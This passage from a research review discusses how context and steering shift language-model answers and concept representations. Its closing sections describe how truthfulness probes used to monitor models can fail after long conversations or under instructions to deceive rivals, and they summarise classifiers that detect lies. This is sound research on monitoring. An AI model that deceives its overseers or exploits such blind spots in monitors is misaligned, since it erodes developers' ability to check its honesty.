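where b represents the model's initial leaning, a the effect of steering and γ the weight of the examples. The exponent makes each further example count for less.

With b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the log-odds after 16 examples are −6 + 4 = −2, a probability of 12 per cent. After 36 examples they are 0, or 50 per cent, and after 64 they are 2, or 88 per cent. Evidence builds up steadily, but behaviour changes mostly around the crossover point, where the probability is 50 per cent. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the crossover comes after 16 examples instead of 36.

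Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 128 example answers that matched one of five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's answer probabilities at r = 0.98. This is impressive for a formula with four constants, but the curves are smooth and the held-out strengths usually lay between strengths used in the fit. The formula was also fitted only to average behaviour, and "belief" here means little more than the probability of an answer. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

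The formula could help explain why a few exchanges can reverse an answer. But it gives steering the same effect on the log-odds in every context, so it can't describe a direction that favours "Yes" in an empty prompt and "No" after a conversation about chakras. It probably works for personas because the steering direction and the examples favour the same concept, and neither changes what an answer means.

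### From answers back to words

The reversals concern answers, so they provide little evidence about what words mean. Lampinen's team scored the vector for "Yes" or "No", which combines the question, the answer and the conversation so far. The meaning of "qualia" inside Gemma could stay the same through the consciousness conversation even as the answer Gemma marks as factual changes. To find out whether the word's meaning had changed, the team would have had to examine the vector for "qualia".

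Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, did measure words, using 23 base models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that directed attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. The word always came last, where the causal mask lets its vector reflect the whole sentence. They then subtracted the word's vector in the neutral sentence from its vector in each of the others. The difference, or displacement, shows how far and in what direction that context moved the word's vector.

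A context moves most words partly in the same direction, though each word's movement also differs from the average. Hu and colleagues found a mean squared angle of 0.43 to 0.75 square radians between each displacement and the average direction. The square roots give typical angles of 38 to 50 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for unrelated directions. They also found that the first principal component accounted for only 7.3 to 14.6 per cent of the displacements' variance, and they conclude that no single direction dominates. That understates what the displacements have in common, because PCA subtracts the average first.

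The individual part varies with the properties of the word. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations between −0.22 and −0.32), and concrete words such as "carpet" deviated less from the common direction than abstract ones such as "belief" (correlations between −0.21 and −0.41). These correlations are modest. The strongest corresponds to about a sixth of the variation in rank.

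The models also arranged words in similar ways. The researchers compared them using CKA, which measures whether words that are close together in one model are also close together in another. CKA is 1 when two arrangements are identical, even if one is rotated or scaled. It stayed above 0.7 at matching depths for most pairs of models. Scrambling the contexts reduced the similarity.

The displacements were also arranged similarly across models. For example, to predict how a context would move a word in Llama, the researchers averaged the displacements of other words in Llama, giving more weight to words whose displacements in Qwen2.5-7B were more similar to the target word's. These predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights, even after the researchers subtracted the movement that all words shared. Models that scored higher on a standard knowledge test tended to have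 displacements more like those of Qwen2.5-32B (r = 0.78).

Hu and colleagues infer that concepts are stable because their relations to one another stay consistent, and flexible because each context moves them differently. But the high CKA scores compare two models reading the same context, so they don't show that one model keeps the same relations among words when the context changes. Also, none of the contexts contradicted a word's meaning, as the redefinition of "doctor" does, or gave the model a role to play. The results are therefore compatible with the reversals in Gemma, and they show that even ordinary framing moves every word in a partly predictable way.

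The reversals matter to the question of overwriting mainly as a warning about method. A researcher who trains a probe on "lender" and "loan" and applies it to "river bank" assumes that the direction for lending means the same in both places. A low score could mean that the lending sense is gone or that the direction no longer represents it. A reversed score is even weaker evidence that the sense was removed, because the probe can still rank the cases almost perfectly once its scores are flipped.

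### Monitoring a model with probes

Developers want to use probes to detect when a model says something it represents as false. A probe that works in short prompts may classify as true the very claims that a long conversation has distorted. Testing the probe on general facts during the conversation would not reveal this problem, because Gemma's direction kept its meaning on those questions. A useful check has to include questions with known answers about the conversation's topic.

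Validating a probe on honest behaviour isn't enough either. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, then compared a probe refitted for each version with one fitted on a reference version and left unchanged. For one version, both probes were perfect on prompts from allies, so a developer could not have used the honest data to decide which to trust. On prompts from rivals, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

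Training a probe on contexts that separate truth from the expected answer should help, as it did for Jayabahu and for Ying and colleagues. But a probe trained to survive one kind of reversal can still fail on another, as the sturdier direction in Gemma did. Reading activations from several layers may add information. Yang, Chan and colleagues trained a classifier on the path that activations take through the layers, and it distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 77 per cent on instructions with unfamiliar wording, and 68 per cent on role-plays that encouraged lying without requesting it, such as a salesperson working for commission.

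Sparse autoencoders may need a different design. Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier activations and a sparse remainder for what the new token adds. In Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary autoencoders did. The predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's in conversations. When the text was a random walk on a graph of words, this part also reflected the graph's structure much more clearly than ordinary features did. When the researchers edited it to move the model to another word on the graph, the model's predictions changed to match the new position for four of nine words.

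They also tried sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The predictable part grouped "man" with "the boat", as the correct reading requires, while ordinary features fit the misleading reading better. Because of the causal mask, the vector at "man" is identical to the one in "The old man slept", so the grouping can't mean that the model had settled on the verb when it reached "man". At most, the vector kept both readings available.

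The new method still assumes that whatever context fails to predict is independent from token to token, and it gives each direction in its dictionary one fixed meaning. It also worked less well in a deep layer of Llama. By separating slow-changing information from new information, a developer could detect when a conversation has moved the model into a role, but would still need to check whether a feature labelled "factual" keeps its meaning in that role.
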